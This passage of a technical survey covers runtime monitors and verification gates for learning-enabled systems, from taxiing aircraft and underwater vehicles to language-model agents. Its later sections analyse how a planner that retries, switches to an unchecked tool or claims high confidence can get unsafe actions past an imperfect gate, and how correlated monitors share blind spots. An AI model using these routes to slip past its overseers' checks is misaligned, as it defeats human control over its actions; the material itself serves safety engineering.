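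If the limits contain the true error rates, the new shield guarantees safety over H steps with a probability of at least βᴴ in this example. For β = 0.95 and 20 steps, that is only 36 per cent, and it is lower still for longer runs. Limits calculated from a mixed set of images also cannot account for lasting changes in the light. With 11,108 images, a 95 per cent confidence interval for TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy runs from about 69 to 71 per cent. Its accuracies in bright light and in the dark both lie far outside that interval, and collecting more images in the same proportions would only narrow it.

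Another line of research replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates a picture for any given position, so that software can verify both networks together. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a taxiing benchmark of this kind. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the line, its angle, and two numbers that vary the rest of the picture. The task is to prove that the steering output stays within a set margin of a simpler, piecewise linear model. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) applies learned models to a smaller network, TinyTaxiNet, on an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. Proofs about generated pictures avoid the question of which images show a taxiway, but someone must still show that the generated pictures cover what a real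 camera would record.

### Several monitors on one taxiing aircraft

Collins Aerospace built a taxiing demonstrator that measures the aircraft's position in other ways and uses these measurements to check the network. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes the design, which follows the ASTM F3269 standard. Three monitors estimate the distance from the centre line without a neural network:

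- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements from satellite navigation. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the line in the camera image with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger estimated error.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements. It takes over if both of the others are unavailable.

A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data, which helps the system decide when to end an intervention.

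A selector chooses the position estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Slowing down also gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates and avoids some unnecessary stops, which matters because an aircraft standing on a runway is a hazard.

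The Collins team generated both components from formal specifications, together with proofs that the components are correct. They used a tool called AGREE to check that the contracts in the system's design fit together. These contracts do not need to guarantee that the network's estimates are accurate, because the monitors limit the effect of its mistakes.

The team tested the system with deliberately badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and tested at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer describes individual demonstrations and gives no failure rates, so the results cannot be compared with the probabilities for TaxiNet.

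The monitors are diverse but not independent. Small errors in measured velocity or acceleration build up over time, so an acceleration error of 0.02 metres per second squared becomes a position error of 4 metres after 20 seconds. The vision monitor therefore resets the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. If the vision monitor identified another painted line 5 metres away as the centre line, it could pass this error to the GPS monitor and then to the inertial monitor. All three would then give the same wrong position, and the selector could work exactly as proved and still choose a wrong estimate.

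The designers could allow a reset only when the two estimates are already close, but this would also block the correction when the GPS monitor has drifted furthest.

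## An underwater vehicle that monitors the assumptions of its own safety proof

A camera image has too many pixels for a proof to cover every possible image, but a network that only steers may take just a few inputs, such as a distance and a heading, which lets software include the network in closed-loop verification. The proof still depends on assumptions about the vehicle, its sensors and its starting position, so researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built monitors that run while an underwater vehicle is moving and estimate whether those assumptions hold.

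### Enclosing every state the system can reach

The usual method is reachability analysis, which begins with a set of possible starting states. For each control step until the end of the run, software calculates a set containing every command the network could give from the current states, then a set containing every state the system could reach next. If no set of states includes an unsafe one, the system is safe throughout the run from every starting state.

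The exact sets are usually too complicated to calculate, so the software encloses them in larger, simpler ones. Suppose the state is a number x, the network's command is −0.5x, and the next state is x plus the command. Then x halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, the command lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Software that keeps only these two ranges must allow for x = 1 with a command of 0.5, so its next range for x is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

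Modern tools avoid most of this growth by tracking how the command depends on the state. If a tool can show that the command is always within 0.01 of −0.5x, the range in this example shrinks towards ±0.02. Every step still adds some error, and a less stable system amplifies it. Tools can also split the starting set into small boxes, where their approximations are more accurate. But halving the range of each of 12 variables even once produces 4,096 boxes.

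Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round of a yearly competition for such tools. Four tools attempted 12 problems, in which the networks had at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Four of the problems show the range of results:

| Problem | Length of run | Control steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance from another | 5 seconds | 50 | All four tools found a proof in under 4 seconds |
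| Drone reaches and holds a height | 5 seconds | 50 | Two tools found a proof, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Cart balances a pole | 10 seconds | 500 | One tool found a proof, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft limits its speed while docking | 40 seconds | 40 | No tool found a proof for the full starting set |

The slower proof for the drone split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. A third tool succeeded only after its users made each starting range a hundredth as wide. For the cart, the successful tool used 40 per cent of each of four ranges, or less than 3 per cent of the starting set by volume. In the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but one tool's enclosure grew too large to be useful. Training can make a network easier to verify. On a navigation problem, one tool needed 412 seconds for an ordinary network and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of inputs.

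### What the proof assumes

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe a vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the sea floor. One learned component estimates the distance and heading to the pipeline from a sideways sonar. Another detects obstacles with a forward sonar, and a neural network steers. The researchers included the steering network in their proof, but the perception network was too complex, so they assumed that its errors stay within a limit. Their analysis lists six assumptions:

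- A1: The vehicle's state is in the set that the proof covers.
- A2: The vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts, within an error limit.
- A3: The measured distance to an obstacle is accurate enough.
- A4: The measured distance and heading to the pipeline are accurate enough.
- A5: The detector misses no obstacle.
- A6: The detector reports no obstacle that does not exist.

Not all of these matter at the same time. If the detector reports no obstacle, it cannot be raising a false alarm, and the steering network does not use the obstacle distance. The condition for verified safety is therefore

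(no obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The published formula has A5 and A6 the other way round, which contradicts the explanation that comes with it. A monitor that required all six assumptions at once would raise unnecessary alarms.

### Combining the monitors' probabilities

The group turned this idea into a three-step method called CoCo, short for confidence composition, in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021).

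Engineers first work out a formula like the one above. To find which states and noise levels the proof covers, they divide the possible combinations into boxes and run the reachability analysis on each box. Together, the boxes that pass form the assumption.

They then build a monitor for each assumption, which outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. A monitor is calibrated if the assumption holds on 90 per cent of the occasions when the output is 0.9, and likewise for every other value. Few monitors are calibrated to begin with, so the method replaces each output m with

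1/(1 + exp(c × log(m/(1 − m)) + d))

and chooses c and d to fit recorded data. With c = −1 and d = 0, the output stays the same.

Finally, a composition function combines the outputs. Ruchkin and colleagues compare five functions for assumptions that must all hold:

| Function | Formula for two monitors | Result for 0.9 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | M₁M₂ | 0.81 |
| Weighted average | w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ | 0.90 |
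| Power product | (M₁M₂)² | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 1/(1 + exp(−w₀ − w₁M₁ − w₂M₂)) | Depends on the data |
| Sequential Bayes | Repeatedly updates a probability from both outputs | Depends on the data |

The weighted average gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less. Logistic regression and sequential Bayes need records of both monitors running together, but separate teams can develop the monitors for the other three methods.

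When two monitors each output 0.9, the probability that both assumptions hold depends on how often the assumptions fail together. If the monitors are calibrated, each assumption fails on 100 of 1,000 such occasions. If the failures are independent, about 10 coincide, so at least one assumption fails on 190 occasions and the probability that both hold is 0.81. That probability is 0.8 if the failures never coincide and 0.9 if they always do. Multiplying the two outputs therefore gives a result at most 0.01 too high. The uncertainty grows quickly with more monitors. For ten monitors at 0.9, the product is 0.35, but the probability that all ten assumptions hold could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

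Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as a cautious assumption unless the failures share a cause. But for assumptions joined by "and", a shared cause makes independence cautious, because the failures coincide and the true probability that all the assumptions hold is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. A shared cause is dangerous when the formula contains "or". Suppose a vehicle needs only one of two sensors, and each works with probability 0.9. Independence gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. If the sensors always fail together, the true probability is 0.9, so the system fails ten times as often as calculated.

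### How far the combined figure can be wrong

Ruchkin and colleagues prove error bounds for two assumptions joined by "and". Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest calibration errors of the two monitors at any output value, and V₁ and V₂ the variances of their outputs. The average calibration error of the product is then at most

max[4e₁e₂, √(V₁V₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂]

For errors of 0.05 and variances of 0.04, this is about 0.14. The corresponding bound for the weighted average is never below 0.5.

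The bound for the product requires the two assumptions to be independent of each other given the combined value. Each monitor's output must contain everything the combined value reveals about the assumption it monitors, and knowing the combined value must not make either output more variable. The researchers say this last condition is hard to prove, though it held in all their experiments.

They also limit how much the product can overestimate. If the product is x, each monitor's output is at least x, because neither output can exceed 1. Under the same independence conditions, the guaranteed probability is only x², even if the monitors are perfectly calibrated. For a combined value of 0.81, that is about 0.66, which is why Ruchkin and colleagues added the more cautious power product.

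These figures estimate the probability that the assumptions hold, whereas an operator wants to know whether the vehicle is safe. The proof guarantees safety when the assumptions hold, and the vehicle may still be safe when they fail, so a figure that does not overestimate the probability that they hold does not overestimate the probability of safety either. To avoid too many false alarms, the assumptions also have to be ones whose failure usually leads to danger.

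### A mountain car and an underwater vehicle

The mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill within 110 steps. It must first climb the opposite slope to gain speed. The proof covered only the gentler of two possible hills. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and sensor noise were within the proof's limits, and the other tested whether the car's motion fitted the model. The researchers collected 2,002 simulated runs.

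The simulated underwater vehicle started 12 to 22 metres from the pipeline, heading towards it, and had to turn sharply to stay between 10 and 50 metres away. Each run had a 33 per cent chance that a fin would stick and limit the turn. The first monitor tracked many weighted guesses of the vehicle's position and heading, and output the share of the total weight that lay within the set covered by the proof. The second monitor tested whether the last four observations fitted the model. The 194 runs produced 3,880 predictions of whether the vehicle would stay within range for the next 30 seconds.

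The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The ranking score is the probability that a monitor's output is higher at a random safe moment than at a random unsafe one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The error is the average gap between the monitor's confidence and the actual frequency of safety.

| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: error | Underwater: ranking | Underwater: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
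| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Power product | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Combining the monitors clearly helped with the car, but for the underwater vehicle the product was only slightly better than the state monitor alone. Sequential Bayes was the best at ranking the underwater situations but had the largest error for the car, so no function was best throughout.

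The product also reduced the worst overestimates. When the researchers grouped the outputs into ten bands, each single monitor overestimated the car's chance of success by about 45 percentage points in its worst band, compared with 18 for the product. For the underwater vehicle, the overestimates were 32 points for each single monitor and 18 for the product. Penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration removed the product's overestimate for the underwater vehicle but raised its average error from 0.11 to 0.31. The heavier penalty barely changed the overestimate for the car, because the model monitor became more overconfident at its highest outputs. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning but not for the final decision about safety.

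The proven bounds provide little information about these results. The underwater monitors' largest calibration errors were about 0.41 and 0.32, which makes the bound for the product at least 0.86. The measured error in predicting the assumptions was 0.11.

The researchers report that the assumptions were roughly independent in both studies. This is partly because they chose the starting position and the stuck fin separately. In the sea, a strong current could push the vehicle out of the set covered by the proof and also make it respond differently from the model. The state monitor uses the model of motion that the other monitor tests, so a stuck fin can also make the position estimate wrong.

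### Learned monitors with the same blind spot

Suppose two learned monitors were trained on the same sonar images, almost all from clear water. The water is murky on 10 per cent of the calibration dives, and both monitored assumptions fail on exactly those dives. If neither monitor can detect murky water, each outputs 0.9 on every dive. Both are perfectly calibrated, and their product, 0.81, is a cautious estimate of the 0.9 probability that both assumptions hold. But neither gives any warning on a murky dive. If the vehicle moves to a harbour where the water is murky on 80 per cent of dives, the true probability falls to 0.2 while the combined output stays at 0.81.

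The same problem weakens a system that relies on either of two monitors to raise an alarm. If each misses 10 per cent of dangerous situations and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a proportion of

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

The probability that both monitors miss a situation is 1 per cent if their misses are independent, 5.5 per cent if the correlation is 0.5, and 10 per cent if they always miss the same situations, in which case the second monitor adds nothing.

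Ruchkin and colleagues recommend monitoring all assumptions about one component together, because they are almost always correlated. For example, a blurry sonar image can cause a missed obstacle, a false alarm or a meaningless distance. The researchers expect assumptions about different components to be independent more often, but murky water could affect both the vehicle's sonars. Logistic regression and sequential Bayes can learn such correlations from joint records, provided the records include murky water.

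Monitors that use different information are less likely to miss the same failures. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor for a network that detects runways: one checks the operating conditions, one checks whether the image resembles the training data, and one looks for abnormal behaviour in the network. The first can use position or weather measurements, while the other two usually depend on the training data or the network itself. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes another option, comparing a camera network's output with lidar or a second camera.

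Monitors based on written rules can also work. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a network failed its safety requirement in 31 of 100 difficult runs without any internal sign of trouble. A monitor built from a written specification detected 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms. The researchers attribute a missed failure to a gap in the specification. Written rules therefore have blind spots too, but not necessarily where the training data has gaps.

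### Calibration when conditions change

Even a monitor with no blind spot can lose its calibration after deployment. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal prediction to limit false alarms on a two-armed robot, but warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a changed environment can invalidate that limit. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) widens the error margin so that the guarantee still holds if conditions change by no more than a set amount. The engineer has to choose that amount before knowing how much conditions will change.

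Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, adjust the margin during operation instead. Their monitor predicts how close a car will come to an obstacle over the next five steps, subtracts a margin for error, and raises an alarm if the result is below the safe distance. The margin depends on a permitted error rate δₜ, which changes after each observation:

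δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target error rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. With their values of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each error lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises δₜ by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one step in ten is an error.

This guarantee needs no assumption about how conditions change, but it applies only to the average over time. With these settings, the error rate over T steps is at most 10 per cent plus 21/T. That allows up to 20.5 per cent over 200 steps, the maximum length of a run in one of their studies. The rule also allows more than 20 errors in a row, which could all happen at the same dangerous corner.

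Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated cars. In the table, recall is the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Method | Missing lidar rays: recall | Missing lidar rays: precision | Crowded track: recall | Crowded track: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 56% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
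| Margin for a limited change | 45% | 87% | 77% | 71% |
| Adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| Adaptive margin and retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

When lidar rays were missing, the adaptive margin met its average guarantee but missed 44 per cent of the violations. Retraining the predictor on situations where it had made large errors solved most of this problem. The guarantee of the method for limited changes did not apply, because the changes in these tests exceeded its limit. The monitor received the exact positions of the car and the obstacles, even when the car's controller had lost part of its lidar data. A monitor that depended on the same lidar could fail along with the controller.

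Calibrating each monitor before combining them, as CoCo does, has a drawback when a requirement covers a period of time. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) finds that calibrating each time step's prediction separately makes the final margin grow with the length of the period. Calibrating the combined result largely avoids this growth, but the network must then solve a harder prediction problem.

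A system can also try to restore familiar conditions. *Monitor and Recover* (2025) describes a method that partly restores a classifier's accuracy by removing noise from images or adjusting their contrast. This adds another loop, and the processed images may differ from those that engineers used to calibrate the other monitors.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing calibration requirements and limits on how conditions may change into a learned component's contract. This makes the assumptions explicit, but something still has to check them while the system runs. If another learned monitor does so, it needs its own calibration data.

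## A verification gate in front of a network that may try again

Most monitors described so far check one command at a time, but a language-model planner usually responds to a rejection by proposing something else. Many systems also generate dozens of candidates and execute the first that passes. Even if the check is rarely wrong about a single proposal, the action the machine performs can quite often be one that the check wrongly accepted.

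In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when a safety argument can rest on the check alone, so that engineers can replace the network freely. They call the source of proposals the generator and the check a gate. If the gate admits no proposal, a fallback takes over.

### Fifty tries at a 5 per cent error rate

Suppose the gate admits any given unsafe action with probability α = 0.05. In the counterexample from Wan and colleagues, all n candidate actions are unsafe, and the gate tests each one using a separate noisy measurement. The generator submits them in turn, and the machine carries out the first that passes. The gate rejects all n with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so an unsafe action gets through with probability

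1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

This is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. The generator does not have to be trying to deceive the gate.

The formula assumes independent errors. If the gate is either wrong about every candidate or wrong about none, the probability stays at 0.05 however many the generator submits. If no two errors coincide, the probabilities add, giving 0.50 after 10 tries and certainty after 20. An engineer who does not know how the errors are related can rely only on the upper limit min(1, nα). Shared errors made a second monitor less useful on the underwater vehicle, but here they reduce the risk.

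An engineer could cap the number of tries and make each test stricter. To keep the total error rate at 0.05 over 50 tries, each test would need an error rate of 0.001. But if there are thousands of possible actions, there may still be an unsafe one that the gate would accept. If the network could predict which one, it would need only one try, and it might learn to do this if it were trained on the gate's decisions.

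### Certifying a set of actions

The remedy is for the gate to calculate a set Â of admissible actions from its own measurements and admit only proposals in Â. An action is viable if it keeps the machine within its safety requirement and leaves the fallback able to take over. The gate makes an error if Â contains any action that is not viable.

For example, the robot in the section on safety filters could approach a wall at no more than half its distance from the wall per second. Suppose it measures a distance of 4 metres, and the true distance is at least 3.5 metres with probability 0.99. The gate certifies every speed up to 1.75 metres per second. An excessive speed can pass only if the true distance is below 3.5 metres, so the risk is at most 1 per cent however many speeds the network submits.

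Wan and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for sound admission. Let ᾱ be the probability that Â contains a nonviable action.

- It is sufficient because the machine carries out a proposal only if it is in Â. If that proposal is not viable, Â must contain a non-viable action. No generator can make this happen with a probability above ᾱ.
- It is necessary because some generator could reach that probability. Imagine one that knows the true state and the set Â. Whenever Â contains a non-viable action, it submits that action and the gate admits it. At all other times it submits some fixed action, which the gate either rejects or rightly admits.

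The worst case over all generators is therefore exactly ᾱ. In the counterexample with 50 candidates, ᾱ is 0.92, although each candidate's error rate is 0.05.

Real planners do not know the true state, so the actual risk may be much lower than ᾱ. But any lower figure depends on an assumption about the planner, which someone would have to recheck after every update.

### From one decision to a whole run

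The equivalence concerns only which proposals the gate lets through. For safety over a run of T steps, Wan and colleagues prove an implication in one direction:

probability of a violation ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

Here η is the probability that the design-time safety argument fails; this argument covers the fallback and the physical model. If it holds and Â never contains a non-viable action, every step either carries out a viable action or engages the fallback from a state it can handle. A violation therefore requires that the argument fail or that Â contain a non-viable action at some step, so its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of these two events. Replacing the network mid-run does not change the bound.

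A system can be safe even if its gate is unsound, because a non-viable action may turn out to be harmless even though it isn't guaranteed to be.

The bound depends on three premises:

- The generator can reach the actuators only through the gate. A rule that skips the check when the planner reports high confidence breaks this premise, because a planner could always report high confidence. Using the planner's suggestions to make Â smaller is harmless.
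- Engineers have certified the fallback for every state in which the gate may engage it.
- The gate has a range of possible states that contains the true one with known probability, whatever the generator does. It then certifies only actions that are viable in every state in the range.

The third premise is easy to get wrong. If the range misses the true state with probability 0.001 at each step, these probabilities sum to 0.5 over 500 steps. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend ranges that hold for the whole run, with a single probability Γ of ever failing. If the gate also calculates Â deterministically, the bound becomes Γ + η. The range also has to cover all the state variables together. Thirteen separate 95 per cent ranges, if independent, all contain their true values only 51 per cent of the time.

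When engineers calibrate ranges on one network's runs, for example with conformal prediction, those ranges may not hold for its replacement, because the new network can take the machine into different states.

The Simplex architecture is a special case with one proposal per step and an exactly known state. Safety filters based on control barrier functions also fit the theorem, because their inequalities define a set of allowed commands. These filters too need an exactly known state and a correct model.

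### Two situations that look alike

Sometimes no gate can make ᾱ small and still be useful. After a collision like the one in San Francisco, for example, a car has to decide whether to pull over. Pulling over is safe if the person is lying clear of the car and dangerous if the person is underneath.

Let δ be the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of anything the gate can observe. If δ is 0, they look identical to the gate, and if δ is 1, it can always tell them apart. The limit follows in three steps:

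1. To be useful, the gate should permit pulling over in the safe situation with probability at least 1 − β.
2. What the gate observes differs by at most δ, so it also permits pulling over in the dangerous situation with probability at least 1 − β − δ.
3. Permitting it there is an error, which may happen with probability at most ᾱ. So 1 − β − δ ≤ ᾱ, or ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

With δ = 0.05, a gate that lets the car pull over in 90 per cent of safe cases also does so in at least 85 per cent of dangerous ones. If the gate may let the car pull over in at most 1 per cent of dangerous cases, it can do so in at most 6 per cent of safe ones.

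Taking more measurements helps only if the sensors respond to the difference. Wan and colleagues show that, for sensors with a linear response and normally distributed noise, δ after T measurements is at most √T/2 times the largest difference in a single reading, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If that difference is 0.1 standard deviations, δ is at most 0.05 after one measurement and 0.5 after a hundred. If no sensor can detect anything under the car, δ stays at zero however long the car waits.

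The machine can still be safe if the designer rules out the dangerous situation in advance or if some action is viable in both situations. Staying put, which Koopman proposed for the Cruise car, is safe for the person in either position. If the gate can't certify any proposal for both situations, it has to engage the fallback.

### Language-model planners with exact rules

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies a gate to language-model agents that call software tools, for example to cancel airline bookings. The agent first writes a plan in a restricted programming language, and an automatic program verifier checks every path through it. In one example, the plan cancels a booking made within the last 24 hours but omits the required check that the passenger has not already flown. The verifier rejects the plan and the model repairs it. While the agent works, a monitor also checks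 each tool call against the rules and the record of earlier calls.

Retrying does not weaken this monitor, because the record is exact and the check always gives the same answer to the same call. In 207 tasks with four language models, the agents never broke a rule, while the other methods reached at most 93 per cent compliance. This result largely follows from the design, because the monitor enforces the same written rules that define a violation. People still had to confirm that the rules captured the airline's policy.

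A blocked agent may be unable to finish a task it has started, so Soteria shows it the remaining branches of the plan. With Soteria, agents completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternative. If no branch is left, the model has to improvise, so Soteria lacks the kind of certified fallback that Wan and colleagues require.

Other systems check whole sets of possibilities before a robot or program acts. *GARV* (2026) checks every route that a high-level robot plan allows, and *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) accepts a set of rules from a language model only if a model checker's worst-case bounds meet every requirement. Generating more candidates does not weaken such a check, but it requires a model of the environment.

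Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, estimate that model from logs. They describe the agent's situation by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it is in a protected folder, and list the permitted tool calls for each combination. After a refusal the agent may try again, and the fourth refusal in a row hands the task to a person. A refused call changes nothing, so repeated tries leave the list as it was. The greatest probability of irreversible harm within k calls from situation s is

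Vₖ(s) = max over permitted calls a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that call a leads to situation s′. Taking the maximum covers every language model that could be choosing the calls.

The logs give only estimates of P, so Baheri and Wei add a margin, which can be large. Suppose a call either does harm or does not, and the system has to estimate 100 combinations of situation and call with 95 per cent confidence overall. Even if the call never did harm in 1,000 records, the calculation must allow for a 6.4 per cent chance of harm. With 100,000 records, the figure is 0.64 per cent. In tests in a file-system sandbox, seven controllers, six of them built on language models, caused no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes.

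### Retrying until an imperfect checker agrees

Many checkers have error rates instead of exact rules. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate how often an agent that retries until its checker accepts ends up with a wrong result. Let ε be the probability that an attempt is wrong, p the probability that the checker accepts a wrong attempt, and r the probability that it rejects a correct one. If attempts are independent, the accepted result is wrong with probability

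q = εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − r))

For a checker with p = 0.05 and r = 0, q is about 0.3 per cent if the planner is wrong 5 per cent of the time and 31 per cent if it is wrong 90 per cent of the time. The checker is the same in both cases, so a safety argument based on it would not hold if the planner changed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already found this pattern in programming tasks. Weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the tests, and the best number of attempts was often below ten.

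Actual checkers can be much worse than the one in this example. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), the checker rejected 61 per cent of invalid results in a set of retail tasks and 17 per cent of correct ones. About 60 per cent of the results were invalid. If an agent kept retrying at these rates until the checker accepted a result, that result would be wrong about 42 per cent of the time. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one step of a calculation to another.

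If one tool fails, an agent may also bypass the gate by retrying with another tool that lacks the same checks. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a system that attaches requirements to the effect instead of the tool, so every file upload needs a content scan and authorisation, however the agent performs it.

A gate that rejects too much can have a similar result. In a pilot study in *VReAct* (2026), a language model judged five plans for looking up information and rejected them all because they did not guarantee what a search would return. No plan could guarantee that, so generating new ones was useless, and the system went ahead without a plan.

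*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that adjusts a rejected manoeuvre until a rule-based check accepts it. This reduced collisions in simulation. The rules are fixed, but they rely on a scene description that comes partly from learned detectors, which may miss a pedestrian.

### When no safe fallback exists

In *DURA-CPS*, Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues (2025) let a language model drive a simulated car through a junction, with an emergency brake as the fallback. They deliberately chose a type of planner that drives relatively poorly. The monitor flagged a danger in 35 of 90 runs, and the car crashed in 8. In some of these crashes the monitor raised the alarm too late for braking to help, and others involved several vehicles. Braking was therefore not a safe fallback in every state where the monitor used it.

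Even a stopped robot can be in danger or in the way. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026) studies a robot that can stop while its language model is still running. The paper counts contacts with a stationary robot separately from close calls. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives a robot with no admissible action four options in order: stop, reverse, generate more varied candidates, and call a person. If the check had a fixed error rate per candidate, generating more candidates would increase the risk when the robot already had no admissible action.

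Stopping a software agent prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of the affected data before each destructive action, so that the system can restore it. A saved copy cannot undo a sent email, so the paper also proposes requiring human approval for irreversible actions outside the system.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, argue that engineering work may have no single safe controller to switch to. In their example, an agent redesigns a battery's cooling plate from eight channels 1.5 millimetres wide to twelve channels 1.6 millimetres wide. It must then build a new simulation mesh, calculate temperature and pressure, and request that the new design become the official version. The design program may report success without changing the width, or the simulation may still use the old mesh.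 If the agent stops at that point, the files contradict one another, and restarting from an old checkpoint may bring back invalid results.

The framework has no universal fallback. It rejects a change with a confirmed violation, holds it if a required fact is unknown, and accepts it only if neither applies and all required checks are complete. It checks again just before the new design becomes official, in case someone else has changed the official version in the meantime. Holding a change protects the official version but does not repair the agent's working files.

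In tests of selected parts, the framework made none of 29 hazardous changes. Wang and colleagues stress that this result measures conformance on a fixed set of cases, not the probability of safety. They also found a software adapter that reported a match despite evidence of a mismatch, and an audit that misread a parameter in the same way. Putting unknown facts on hold does not prevent such errors, because the system records the wrong fact as known.

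### Several checkers voting

Exact rules are hard to write for some judgements, such as whether opening a database to the internet is a reasonable response to a connection fault. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) has several language models vote on each change to a cloud system. The models have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and in some roles a confident rejection counts as a veto. The test used two, four or seven voters, with more for riskier changes.

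He and Yu prove that no change can take effect without a valid vote, provided the gate controls every route to the system and its signing keys are secure. They do not claim to prove that approved changes are safe, and they measured this on artificial scenarios instead:

| Checker | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
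| Several copies of one model vote | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Different models and roles vote | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The quorum of identical models used a compact model, while the mixed quorum included larger ones, so diversity may not explain the whole difference. When He and Yu simulated fully correlated errors, the mixed quorum approved 8.4 per cent of unsafe changes.

Other studies found that different models share many errors. If n judges have an average error correlation of φ, they provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the prompt did not eliminate shared errors.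 These judges assessed text, so the figures may differ for cloud systems.

A quorum also checks each proposal separately. He and Yu tested it on fixed proposals, not on an agent that revises a change after each rejection. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.3 per cent, an agent that submitted 50 unsafe changes would have a 14 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A mixed quorum lowers the error rate, but the risk still grows with the number of tries.

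All votes in this system go to one gate, and Wan and colleagues' theorem also covers only one gate. With a single controller, the observations and the commands actually given determine which states the machine could be in. Barrett and Lafortune showed in 2000 that this generally fails with several controllers, because what each controller can infer depends on what the others would have done in situations it can't observe. If one gate controlled a car's brakes and another its steering, the risk would have to be recalculated for the two together.

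## Mobile networks run by many independent control programs

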